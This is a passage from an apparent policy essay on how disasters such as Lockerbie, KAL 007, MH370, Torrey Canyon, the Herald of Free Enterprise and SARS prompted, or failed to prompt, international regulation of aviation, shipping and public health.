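The bombing of two airliners on 21 February 1970 had a clearer effect on the next treaty. A Swissair flight crashed, killing all 47 people on board, while an Austrian Airlines flight was able to land. The Commonwealth's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts Against the Safety of Civil Aviation*, a legal commentary, reports that the bombings led to an extraordinary session of ICAO's Assembly in Montreal that June. The Assembly adopted a declaration, reprinted in ICAO's *Assembly Resolutions in Force* (2013), that refers to an "alarming increase" in hijackings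 and violence.

The Assembly told ICAO's legal committee to draft a convention on sabotage and other attacks, and the committee did so in London that autumn. States adopted the convention in Montreal on 23 September 1971, nineteen months after the bombings. ICAO estimated that bombs destroyed 22 aircraft and killed more than 400 people between 1949 and 1970. The danger was therefore two decades old when two bombs on one day led governments to start drafting.

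Both conventions punish attackers after the event. In December 1988 a small amount of Semtex, a plastic explosive that is hard to detect, destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. The following year the Security Council urged ICAO to intensify work on a system for marking such explosives. In 1991 states adopted a convention in Montreal that bans making plastic explosives without a chemical marker that detectors can pick up. Lockerbie is the obvious cause, since the treaty deals with the material the bombers used. The treaty did not enter into force until June 1998, almost ten years after the attack.

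Its drafters did make later changes easier. ICAO's Council can propose a new technical requirement, which takes effect unless five or more parties object within ninety days, though it does not bind a state that objects. ICAO used this procedure to raise the minimum concentration of one marker from 0.1 to 1 per cent without a new treaty.

Between 1970 and 1988, states held three conferences to add hijacking, sabotage and attacks on airports to the list of crimes, though in principle they could have covered all three at once. Huang reports that the air lawyer Bin Cheng doubted whether this "piecemeal and purely reactive approach" was the best way to deal with terrorism. Huang answers that the delegates in The Hague barely agreed on hijacking alone, and might have ended up with nothing if they had tried to do more. This seems right about 1970, but it does not explain why states took until 1988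 to add attacks on airports.

### KAL 007 and the ban on shooting down airliners

In these treaties the attackers were private individuals. States had also been shooting down airliners, and were slower to make rules about that.

In July 1955 Bulgarian forces shot down an Israeli airliner that had strayed into Bulgarian airspace, killing all 58 people on board. The UN General Assembly called on states to avoid such incidents, and ICAO began a study. In 1956 ICAO found that several countries' laws allowed their forces to fire on an aircraft that had left its permitted route, in some cases without warning. Governments disagreed about whether shooting down an unarmed civil aircraft was already illegal.

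In February 1973 Israeli forces shot down a Libyan airliner over the occupied Sinai Peninsula, killing 110 people. Later that year Israeli military aircraft diverted a Lebanese airliner. Eight days before a diplomatic conference in Rome, ICAO's Council asked the delegates to extend the security treaties to unlawful acts by states. The conference did not agree on any amendment.

Ten years later, on the night of 31 August to 1 September 1983, Korean Air Lines Flight 007 left its planned route and entered Soviet airspace. A Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. According to the editors' notes to ICAO's *Action with Regard to the Downing of the Korean Air Lines Aircraft* (1984), the Council condemned the destruction of the aircraft on 6 March 1984 by 20 votes to 2, with 9 abstentions, in a secret ballot. On 10 May an extraordinary session of the Assembly unanimously added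 Article 3 *bis* to the Chicago Convention, which requires every state to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. States may still order an intruding aircraft to land, and their rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence, are unchanged.

The shooting down of KAL 007 plainly triggered the agreement. Governments had discussed the problem for 28 years and the Rome conference had produced nothing, yet they agreed on an article within about eight months of the shooting. It is less clear why this disaster led to an agreement when earlier ones had not. The death toll was higher, and the confrontation between the superpowers made the case impossible to treat as a local dispute. The unanimous vote suggests that the Assembly also found wording that did not require anyone to accept blame. The article sets out what every state must do, so states that would not vote to condemn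 the Soviet Union could support it.

After states agreed on the text, the article still needed 102 ratifications, according to ICAO's *Amendment of Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1984). It entered into force on 1 October 1998, more than fourteen years later. In July 1988, while ratification was pending, the American navy shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

How much the delay mattered depends on what the law was before. Several lawyers who helped draft the article thought that the ban already existed in customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them out of a sense of obligation. The drafters chose the words "recognize that every State must refrain" to convey this. Another lawyer, whose study Huang discusses, argued that the article was stricter than customary law, which had sometimes allowed a state to fire on a civil aircraft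 after a warning if important security interests were at stake. On that view, states that opposed the ban could rely on the looser customary rule until 1998.

### Safety audits without a triggering crash

ICAO's most intrusive power came from a less dramatic problem: it often did not know whether governments followed its standards. For its first fifty years, it wrote standards and left governments to apply them. Few governments told ICAO whether they did, and some lacked the expertise to work out where their own rules differed. Michael Milde, a former head of ICAO's legal bureau, compared the standards to the emperor's new clothes.

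ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* traces the audits to a 1992 Assembly resolution. In it, the Assembly noted concern that some states might have difficulty supervising their airlines, repeated that supervision was each state's duty, and asked richer members for money and technical help, but it did not create any inspections.

According to the trade magazine Flight International, the US Federal Aviation Administration began its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities in 1992. It assessed those of countries with which the United States had aviation treaties, using ICAO's standards as the benchmark. The results could affect the access of a country's airlines to the American market.

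ICAO's own programme began with voluntary assessments, funded by voluntary contributions. The Council approved them in 1995 after some states complained that the organisation had no way of checking whether members met their obligations. The assessments covered pilot licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* reports that the organisation's staff carried out 67 assessments within two years and that the results confirmed a worldwide problem.

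In November 1997 ICAO presented these results to a conference of the heads of national aviation authorities, who made 38 recommendations. They wanted regular, mandatory audits of every member. Some governments were willing to disclose their results only if everyone else had to do the same. In 1998 ICAO's Assembly approved the programme by consensus, and the audits began on 1 January 1999. Warwick, who reported on that Assembly from Montreal, put the cost of the first three years at $5 million for 185 countries.

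Although the audits are called mandatory, ICAO can only propose an audit and needs the state's consent to carry it out. Its lawyers gave this advice after Senegal's representative on the Council asked in June 1997 whether compulsory audits were compatible with national sovereignty. Each government therefore signs an agreement with ICAO before the auditors arrive. Huang regards the signature as a formality, because a government that refused would make other countries suspicious of its airlines. In the first round ICAO audited 181 states and missed seven, mainly because they were too dangerous to visit.

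The auditors examine documents, visit the national authority and report what they find. The government must then write a plan to correct the deficiencies. After the auditors had returned to 162 countries, the average share of requirements that states had not effectively implemented was 17.5 per cent, down from 32.6 per cent after the initial audits. Even countries with advanced aviation industries discovered that they departed from international standards in ways they had never reported.

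#### Why did governments accept audits?

There are three plausible explanations: crashes, American pressure and the deficiencies that ICAO had measured.

ICAO attributes its audit programme to "widespread concerns" about safety oversight, and no crash is named as the cause in any account of the audits. A crash may have contributed indirectly, since the American assessments began two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and 73 people died. Aircraft also crashed throughout the 1990s, which must have kept governments worried, but the same could be said of almost any decade, so this is too general to count as a triggering event.

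American pressure probably mattered more. The United States was already judging other countries' regulators, and a common audit meant that it would no longer be the only judge. In 1998 European countries also began to share information about foreign aircraft and airlines that broke the rules. Assad Kotaite, the president of ICAO's Council, told Warwick that ICAO itself had initiated the move to compulsory audits. Kotaite had an interest in giving ICAO the credit, but his account fits the sequence of meetings and does not rule out American influence on the governments that voted.

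The best-supported explanation for the compulsory audits is the deficiencies that ICAO had measured. ICAO inspected 67 countries that had volunteered, found that many could not supervise their airlines properly, and showed the results to the officials who then asked for compulsory audits. Commercial and American pressure made governments more willing to listen. This is the clearest case in aviation of governments accepting closer supervision without a particular disaster.

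Publicity has since made the audits harder to ignore. At first, ICAO gave the full report only to the audited country and a summary to the others. From the mid-2000s it shared full reports with all members, and in 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed that it could put results on its public website. ICAO's auditors, unlike peer reviewers in nuclear safety, score countries against the same written standards, so passengers can compare countries.

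### Security audits after 11 September 2001

Within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Assembly met and told the Council to consider a programme of airport security audits. A conference of ministers endorsed the idea in February 2002 and asked for audits to start in 2003.

The attacks also weakened governments' resistance to international rules on domestic flights. In December 2001 the Council considered a standard that would extend security principles to domestic flights "to the extent practicable". Australia's representative was unsure that the organization had the authority, and the British representative thought ICAO was starting to exceed its powers. Both then voted for the standard, which passed unanimously. On 6 March 2002 the Council asked for a legal opinion on whether rules about locked cockpit doors could apply to domestic flights. Nine days later, without waiting for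 the answer, it recommended that states apply them.

ICAO would probably not have introduced security audits when it did without the attacks. But it could act quickly because it had spent almost three years auditing safety and already had auditors, a method and a model agreement. The security auditors also visited airports, and ICAO kept their reports confidential to avoid revealing weaknesses to attackers.

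### Tracking aircraft after MH370

On 8 March 2014 Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 (MH370) disappeared on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. Its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to air traffic control, stopped transmitting less than an hour after take-off. Searchers spent years looking for the aircraft in the southern Indian Ocean but never found the main wreckage.

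In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, and searchers took almost two years to find its flight recorders. French investigators recommended that regulators study whether airliners should regularly transmit their position, but governments did not make such transmissions compulsory. After MH370 disappeared, Malaysia's investigators asked ICAO to look at tracking again, and ICAO called a special meeting on the subject in May 2014.

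In November 2015 the Council adopted a standard that requires airlines to track large passenger aircraft over the oceans at least every fifteen minutes where air traffic control does not already receive their positions that often. The standard has applied since November 2018. In March 2016 the Council added a requirement that new aircraft automatically transmit their position every minute when in distress. ICAO planned to apply this from 2021 but postponed it.

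The disappearance of MH370 prompted action on a measure that investigators had proposed after an earlier crash. The fifteen-minute standard might not have solved the mystery, because someone may have switched off the aircraft's equipment. Tracking also does little to prevent crashes, but it helps rescuers reach survivors and investigators locate wreckage, and aviation relies heavily on investigators' findings.

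### How aviation learns from small events

Under the Chicago Convention, the country where a serious accident happens must open an inquiry, and the country where the aircraft is registered may send observers. The inquiry's only purpose under ICAO's standards is to prevent further accidents, not to decide who was to blame, which courts can still do in separate proceedings. The two are separate because a mechanic who expects an investigator's notes to become evidence for the prosecution has good reason to say little. Investigators recommend changes during the inquiry and are supposed to publish a final report, if possible within a year.

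Incidents in which nobody is hurt can be just as informative, if people hear about them. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood when they could safely descend, and narrowly missed a ridge in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines, much as the discovery at Ignalina did not reach other Soviet nuclear plants. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

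In 1976 the American government set up a confidential system for reporting such incidents. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report to the regulator that could punish them. ICAO's standards now require its members to have reporting systems too. The American system was set up after a disaster, but it is meant to let regulators act on later dangers before anyone dies.

A warning is also more useful if somebody has the authority to act on it. At ICAO, specialists draft a change to a standard, governments comment, and the Council votes. The change then takes effect unless a majority of member states disapprove. Kotaite told Warwick in 1998 that states had never disapproved a standard. This process let ICAO adopt a tracking standard twenty months after MH370 and apply it three years later, while Article 3 *bis*, an amendment to the treaty itself, took fourteen years to ratify. It also means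 that minor technical improvements can be adopted without the attention of ministers and parliaments, and so without a catastrophe to attract it.

The procedure works less well for countries with few specialists. Huang warns that the minority of states with advanced aviation systems hold more and more of the influence over standards that every state has to apply.

### Accident rates and audit scores

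Flying is now very safe, though the figures vary from year to year. Airlines carried almost 5 billion passengers on 38 million flights in 2025. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* gives these figures for scheduled commercial flights by aircraft over 5.7 tonnes:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 95 | 85 |
| Accidents per million departures | 2.6 | 2.2 |
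| Fatal accidents | 10 | 4 |
| Deaths | 296 | 387 |

More people died in 2025 than in 2024, although there were fewer fatal accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Mixed Results* (2026) attributes 260 of the deaths to the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in Ahmedabad on 12 June. The 2025 record also looks better compared with 2024 than with 2023, when ICAO (2025) counted only 66 accidents and 72 deaths, at a rate of 1.87 accidents per million departures.

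The average audit score reached 69 per cent in 2025, so states have still not implemented a large part of the required safety oversight. This score cannot be compared with the results of the first audits, which covered only three annexes. States are weakest at fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and inspecting airlines regularly. It is hard to say how much the audits have reduced accidents, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved.

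ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024* gives an average score of 56 per cent for accident investigation, against almost 69 per cent for oversight as a whole. In *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* (Lampert, 2026), an executive of the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, says that countries publish final reports for only about half of the accidents they investigate under international rules. Without a final report, airlines and regulators elsewhere may never learn what went wrong.

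## What moved governments to regulate shipping together?

Merchant shipping was centuries old before it had an international organisation, whereas governments created ICAO before most people had flown. From the mid-nineteenth century, governments agreed on treaties about specific matters such as signals and collisions. In 1889 a conference in Washington considered creating a permanent shipping body but declared it not "expedient" for the present. IMO's *Convention on the International Maritime Organization* attributes the refusal to shipowners, who were suspicious of any attempt to control their business.

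### The Titanic and the first safety convention

The Titanic sank in April 1912 and more than 1,500 people died. Delegates from 13 countries met in London in late 1913, and on 20 January 1914 they signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Lord Mersey, who had led the British inquiry into the sinking, also led the British delegation. Much of the convention deals with what had gone wrong that night. It required a lifeboat place for everyone on board, regular crew drills and continuous radio watches on the more important ships, and it set up a patrol to warn of icebergs. Governments appear to have begun writing these rules together only after the disaster.

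The First World War began before any country had ratified the convention. According to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*, only Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden later did. Britain ratified on 30 December 1914 but reserved the right to delay enforcing some provisions until the fighting ended.

Sources disagree about whether the convention ever took effect. IMO's *History of life-saving appliances requirements* states that the war prevented it, while the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* gives 1 July 1915 as the date of entry into force. That record contains an error, however, as it dates Romania's ratification to 1905, nine years before the treaty existed. Both accounts may be nearly right, because the convention probably became law for the few states that had ratified it but had little effect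 in wartime. Governments agreed on new versions in 1929, 1948, 1960 and 1974.

### Ten years to start an organisation

The IMO was founded as part of a broader effort in the 1940s to create international agencies for many subjects, not in response to a shipwreck. A conference in Geneva adopted its convention on 6 March 1948. It was called the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization until 1982. The convention could take effect only once 21 states had joined, including seven with merchant fleets of at least a million gross tons. Egypt and Japan were the last two needed. They joined on 17 March 1958, and the organisation first met in January 1959.

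The main obstacle was economic. The 1948 convention mentioned safety briefly and did not mention pollution, but it made the organisation responsible for encouraging governments to stop discriminating against foreign ships, and for considering "unfair restrictive practices" by shipping companies. Some governments feared interference with their own shipping industries and laws. Others thought the few countries that dominated shipping had written the convention for their own benefit.

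Many of the states that did join added reservations, and several warned in identical words that they might have to consider leaving if the organisation took up commercial questions. The organisation therefore had to limit itself mainly to technical work, especially on safety. Shipowning countries were also powerful within it, with eight of the 14 seats on its first Maritime Safety Committee reserved for the largest of them.

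### Torrey Canyon and the missing law

By then governments already had a treaty on oil pollution. In the early 1950s tanker crews normally washed their cargo tanks with water and pumped the oily mixture into the sea. In 1954 a conference called by the British government banned such discharges near land and in some especially vulnerable areas. The IMO took over this treaty, extended the protected areas in 1962 and set up a subcommittee on oil pollution in 1965. Governments were responding to a chronic nuisance, and the IMO's *MARPOL* (1998) acknowledges that pollution was still a minor concern for the organisation.

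On 18 March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground on the Seven Stones reef, off the south-western tip of England, and spilled about 120,000 tons of crude oil, the largest spill recorded at the time. The 1954 treaty dealt mainly with deliberate discharges, so it was of little use after an accident.

No treaty gave a coastal state the right to act against a foreign ship on the high seas, even if the ship's oil was drifting towards the coast. There was also no treaty under which people could claim compensation. According to Rares, in *Ships that changed the law*, claimants had to find a court with jurisdiction and a legal basis for suing, and the shipowner could then limit its liability.

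The IMO's Council held a special meeting on 4 and 5 May, less than seven weeks after the grounding, and set up a legal committee. A British minister told Parliament that the committee would start work in June (Hansard, 1967). In November 1968 the IMO's Assembly, in which all members have a vote, passed a resolution titled *Convening of a Conference on "Torrey Canyon" Matters* (1968).

The conference met in Brussels and adopted a convention on intervention on 29 November 1969. IMO's *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* explains that a coastal state may take the measures needed on the high seas to protect its coast from oil after an accident. It must consult the ship's flag state (the country where the ship is registered) and pay compensation if it does more damage than the convention permits. The same conference adopted a convention on shipowners' liability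 for oil damage, and governments added an international compensation fund in 1971. The two 1969 conventions entered into force in 1975.

The Torrey Canyon spill almost certainly triggered the 1969 conventions. The IMO had no legal committee before then, and the resolution that called the conference named the ship.

### How a second run of accidents rescued MARPOL

The spill's connection with the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) is less direct. IMO describes the Torrey Canyon as essentially the start of the events that led to MARPOL, but governments adopted the convention only on 2 November 1973, more than six years after the spill. By then they were also worried about larger tankers, the growing trade in chemicals and the environment in general. The spill probably brought the convention forward, but it is hard to say by how much.

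The disaster drew attention to oil pollution from ships, but MARPOL dealt with much more than accidents. Ships released an estimated 1.5 million tonnes of oil into the sea in 1979, of which only 257,000 tonnes came from accidents. Most of the rest came from routine operations, such as washing tanks.

One of the main new rules required large new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, so that it would not mix with oil. States with large shipping interests opposed this at first. They accepted it partly because there were already enough tankers for another decade, so owners would not have to buy the new kind soon. The United States also wanted tankers to have double bottoms, but the conference refused.

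To take effect, MARPOL needed ratification by 15 states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified it, and together they had less than one per cent of the tonnage. States could opt out of the annexes on packaged goods, sewage and garbage, but they had to accept those on oil and chemicals together. Some governments could not yet solve the technical problems of handling chemical waste.

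In December 1976 the tanker Argo Merchant ran aground off Massachusetts. It carried 27,000 tons of oil, less than a quarter of the Torrey Canyon's cargo, but the slick threatened New England's beaches and an important fishing ground. Several other tankers had accidents in or near American waters that winter and the following year. In May 1977 the United States asked the IMO's Council to consider stricter rules. In February 1978 a conference of 61 states adopted a protocol that absorbed the 1973 convention.

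The protocol extended the rule on separate ballast tanks to much smaller new tankers. It also let states join without applying the chemical rules for the first three years. The United States made clear that it would push for laws making the new standards compulsory, which encouraged other maritime countries to ratify so that their shipowners would stay competitive.

A month after the conference, the Amoco Cadiz spilled 223,000 tons of oil off Brittany. The spill came too late to influence the protocol, though it may have encouraged governments to ratify it. MARPOL entered into force on 2 October 1983, more than sixteen years after the Torrey Canyon ran aground. Its annex on sewage, which rarely makes international news, took effect only in September 2003.

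Governments rejected double bottoms in 1973 but reconsidered the idea after another spill. In March 1989 the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and the following year the United States passed a law requiring double hulls on tankers that called at its ports. It then asked the IMO to make double hulls compulsory everywhere. The oil industry objected to the cost of converting existing ships, but in 1992 governments amended MARPOL to require double hulls on new tankers and phase them in on existing ones. American pressure mattered as well as the spill, because tankers without double hulls were going to lose access to American ports anyway.

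### Letting silence count as consent

Adopting an amendment to a shipping treaty used to achieve little. Under most early conventions, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it, so a government could delay it by doing nothing. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 SOLAS convention six times between 1966 and 1973, but IMO's *Conventions* reports that none received enough acceptances. IMO's *1971 (Tanks) Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution* (1971) would have limited the size of cargo tanks to reduce the amount of oil a damaged tanker could lose, but these limits never took effect either.

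In the early 1970s the IMO adopted "tacit acceptance". An amendment no longer had to wait for enough parties to accept it, and instead took effect on a set date unless enough of them objected before then. Changes to ICAO's standards work in much the same way. The 1974 SOLAS convention normally gives governments two years to object to a technical amendment. The amendment is blocked if more than a third of the parties object, or if parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. The Maritime Safety Committee can shorten the objection period to one year, and amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

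Governments made this change because of a backlog of unaccepted amendments, and no particular disaster seems to have prompted it. The change does not apply to new treaties, which states still have to ratify. The 1974 convention itself did not enter into force until May 1980.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized. Vandenborn (2018) gives the death toll as 193 of the 539 people on board. The official inquiry, led by Lord Justice Sheen, blamed the company's managers as well as the crew. Sheen described management's failures as "the disease of sloppiness".

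According to IMO's *Safety management and safety culture*, the IMO Assembly asked later in 1987 for guidelines on how companies should manage the safety of ferries like the Herald. It adopted guidelines on ship management in 1989, revised them in 1991, and adopted the International Safety Management (ISM) Code in November 1993. The code requires the shipowner, or whoever has taken over responsibility for the ship, to have a safety management system.

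In 1994 governments added a chapter to SOLAS that made the code compulsory. It applied to passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers from 1 July 1998 and to most other cargo ships from July 2002. *Double sides and raised bow in '07*, an article in the trade magazine *The Motorship*, reports that several operators had their bulk carriers reclassified as general cargo ships, which faced the later deadline, apparently to avoid the code.

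The Herald disaster almost certainly prompted the 1987 request, which covered only ferries. It was only part of the reason for the compulsory code for nearly all ships, because the IMO was also responding to other serious accidents of the late 1980s. Enforcement still depends on governments, mainly those of the countries where ships are registered, although inspectors can stop an unsafe foreign ship from leaving port. The IMO's audits of its members became mandatory only in January 2016, seventeen years after ICAO's.

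### Assessing the risk first

Apart from its code for autonomous ships, the IMO's main attempt to act before disasters happen is a method called formal safety assessment. IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment* traces even this method partly to a disaster, the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. Britain proposed the method to the IMO in 1993, and the IMO approved guidelines for it in 2002.

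Analysts first list what might go wrong, then estimate how likely and how serious each accident would be. They devise measures to reduce the risk, compare their costs and benefits, and make recommendations. One way to compare measures is to divide each one's extra cost by the number of deaths analysts expect it to prevent. For example, a hypothetical measure that costs $600,000 per ship and prevents 0.2 expected deaths over the ship's lifetime costs $3 million per death prevented.

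The best-known test of the method concerned bulk carriers, which carry loose cargo such as ore and can sink very quickly when a hold floods. Damage to the side of the hull accounted for about half of their casualties, so several assessments considered whether new ships should have a second skin along the sides. Some supported the idea, but one published by Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, found that thicker steel and anti-corrosion coatings were much more cost-effective.

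In December 2002 the Maritime Safety Committee agreed in principle to require double sides on bulk carriers. The Prestige, a tanker rather than a bulk carrier, had just sunk off Spain, and one delegate told The Motorship that the sinking "changed the mood in the committee". Delegates wanted to be seen to act, partly because they feared that the European Union would otherwise make its own rules.

Greece then commissioned Strathclyde University to critique the assessments. In 2004 the committee dropped the requirement by 32 votes to 22, with 15 abstentions, as The Motorship's *Double side skin no longer mandated for bulk carriers* reports. Japan was among the countries that wanted to keep it, even though its own study had favoured corrosion control. The calculations evidently did not settle the vote, but they made the requirement easier to challenge than a rule based only on public alarm, because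 they gave Greece something definite to dispute.

Psaraftis (2002), in *Maritime Safety*, argued that such assessments are difficult to carry out and that officials seldom use them when under pressure to act quickly. Psaraftis did not object in principle to learning from disasters, but complained that governments often learn the wrong lesson and change the design of ships, when most accidents are mainly due to human failings. American investigators, for example, blamed the Exxon Valdez spill partly on a tired officer and an understaffed traffic service, but the main remedy was the double hull. The criticism is fair, though a double hull can keep the oil in regardless of who made the mistake. The ISM Code is an exception to this focus on design, since it deals with how companies are run.

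The method remains a small part of the IMO's work. IACS, the association of societies that inspect and certify ships, lists about two dozen studies in three decades in its *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026). IACS, which contributed some of the studies, credits those on bulk carriers with making these ships safer. It also reports that governments have recently considered studies on fires aboard ferries and container ships. The studies are scattered among the papers of many meetings, and IACS asked the IMO to keep them in one place.

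## Why did repeated epidemics change the health rules so slowly?

Ships had long spread diseases from port to port, and governments responded with quarantines that held up trade. In 1851 they held the first international conference on the problem, mainly because of cholera. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces the basic bargain of health law to that meeting: a state should tell others about an outbreak, and they should not restrict its trade more than necessary. In 1951 WHO's members combined the many conventions adopted since 1851 into a single set of rules, which they renamed the International Health Regulations in 1969.

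WHO's members adopt the International Health Regulations in the World Health Assembly, where each has one vote. According to the American Society of International Law's *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations*, the rules then bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline. Silence counts as consent, as it does for technical amendments to shipping treaties. The Regulations changed so little for so long because governments took a long time to agree on new rules, not because ratification was slow.

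### Three diseases, and good reasons to hide them

By the 1990s states had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. AIDS, first described in 1981, was never added. Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, write that the rules restricted WHO to information from governments. If WHO learned of an outbreak from a newspaper, it had no authority to use the report.

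Governments often had reason to keep quiet about outbreaks. When India reported plague in the city of Surat in 1994, several countries stopped flights and refused Indian goods, although the Regulations were supposed to prevent excessive restrictions. Travellers also stay away without an official ban. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that Chinese hotels lost 80 per cent of their guests during the SARS epidemic of 2003.

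Reporting an outbreak can also bring medical help and vaccines, as Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) point out in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*. But a government can be fairly sure of losing tourists and much less sure of getting help. Local officials face the same choice. One epidemiologist interviewed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* had investigated cholera in a tourist resort that did not want to declare an outbreak.

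### The revision that SARS unlocked

In May 1995 the World Health Assembly told WHO's Director-General to revise the Regulations. Epidemics had prompted even this first step. Cholera had returned to Latin America in 1991, plague had caused panic in India, and Ebola was spreading in Zaire as the delegates met. But none of these outbreaks made governments hurry. A 1998 draft would have required states to report groups of symptoms instead of named diseases, but the idea did badly in trials and WHO dropped it.

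Eight years after the Assembly's request, there was still no agreed text, and the revision was moving away from binding duties. *Emerging Trends in International Law Concerning Global Infectious Disease Control*, an article published in March 2003, reports that WHO had come to rely on an information network instead. By WHO's account, the network had helped it identify and investigate hundreds of outbreaks since 1998. But the network drew on unofficial sources, and the article objects that the Regulations did not permit this. It also suggests that the revision might end the old system of rules.

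SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a new coronavirus, was already spreading. According to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, the Chinese health ministry told WHO on 11 February 2003 of 300 cases and five deaths. It later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun in November 2002. Later in February, an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong. The virus eventually reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and killed about 800 of them. Estimates of the economic cost range from $30 billion to $100 billion. China's silence was disastrous, but it did not break the Regulations, because SARS was not one of the three diseases they covered.

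In May 2003 the Assembly set up a working group of governments to finish the revision. It also told WHO to take unofficial reports into account in the meantime. WHO's members adopted the new Regulations on 23 May 2005, and they entered into force in June 2007.

| | Old Regulations, by the 1990s | Regulations of 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| What states must report | Cholera, plague and yellow fever | Any event that may be an international public health emergency, within 24 hours |
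| What WHO may use | Information from governments | Unofficial sources too, though WHO must ask the government to verify them |
| International alarm | None | The Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" |
| Preparation at home | Mainly at ports, airports and borders | A national system to detect and respond to outbreaks |

Officials answer four questions to decide whether to report an event. Is its impact on public health serious? Is it unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the event is reportable. The system can therefore cover a disease that nobody has named yet, as well as chemical and radiation accidents. A few diseases, including SARS and new types of human influenza, are always reportable.

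SARS was very probably a triggering event, although it killed fewer than 1,500 people. Just before it, the revision was moving away from binding duties to report, and two years later states had accepted much wider ones. *Global Public Health Security* also mentions bioterrorism and the growth of international travel as influences, but those concerns were already present before 2003, when the talks were making no progress. The Regulations of 2005 are another case of rules that officials proposed early and governments adopted only after a disaster.

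The new rules still depended heavily on governments. When WHO declares an emergency, it issues recommendations that states may ignore, and there is no penalty for failing to report. *The New International Health Regulations and the Federalism Dilemma* notes that states were supposed to put their detection and response systems fully in place within five years of the Regulations taking effect. By 2014, only about a third said they had done so.

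### Ebola and a reform without a treaty

Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak to WHO in March 2014, and the disease soon spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when almost a thousand people had died. In 2015 the Associated Press obtained internal emails showing that senior officials had worried a declaration would anger the affected governments and damage their economies. The same fear of lost trade that had made governments conceal outbreaks was now making WHO hesitate too. More than 11,000 people had died by the time the epidemic ended in 2016.

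Several expert panels reviewed what had gone wrong. WHO commissioned one of them, chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB. The panel criticised the late declaration and found that WHO lacked the capacity and culture to run an emergency operation. It also found that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended. It suggested incentives for reporting outbreaks and sanctions for excessive restrictions, but governments adopted neither.

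The epidemics did lead to changes in WHO itself, which gained a contingency fund in 2015 and a Health Emergencies Programme in 2016, with a single budget and chain of command. Countries could also invite outside experts to assess how well prepared they were, much as they invite review teams to nuclear power stations. None of this required a new treaty. Doing without one was partly reasonable, because the Regulations already required states to report Ebola and allowed WHO to declare an emergency sooner. The problem was that WHO had used its power late and many states had not built the systems they had promised. But governments also avoided the harder question of what should happen to a state that ignores the rules.

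### The warnings of 2019

In 2018 WHO and the World Bank created the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group of political leaders and health experts. Its first report, *A World at Risk*, warned in September 2019 that a fast-moving respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. The Board had also reviewed the recommendations governments received after the influenza pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic. It found that governments had carried out many of them badly or not at all, and described "a cycle of panic and neglect".

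A month after the Board's warning, the Global Health Security Index, which American researchers compile, gave countries an average score of about 40 out of 100 and found none fully prepared.

The Board wanted heads of government to take responsibility for preparedness and spend more on it, and it set most of its targets for September 2020, but little happened in response. China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. It would be unfair to expect governments to have met the targets in three months, but most of the advice was already years old. Officials had publicly described this kind of disaster in some detail, which suggests that governments did not simply fail to see it coming.

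### COVID-19 and the amended Regulations

WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, when there were fewer than a hundred confirmed cases outside China. Many governments did little until March, when the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called COVID-19 a pandemic. Only the January declaration had legal force under the Regulations. WHO later estimated that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic.

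In May 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of COVID-19, recommended that governments adopt a pandemic convention within six months. Governments took nearly seven months to decide to negotiate one, at a special session of the World Health Assembly that ended on 1 December 2021.

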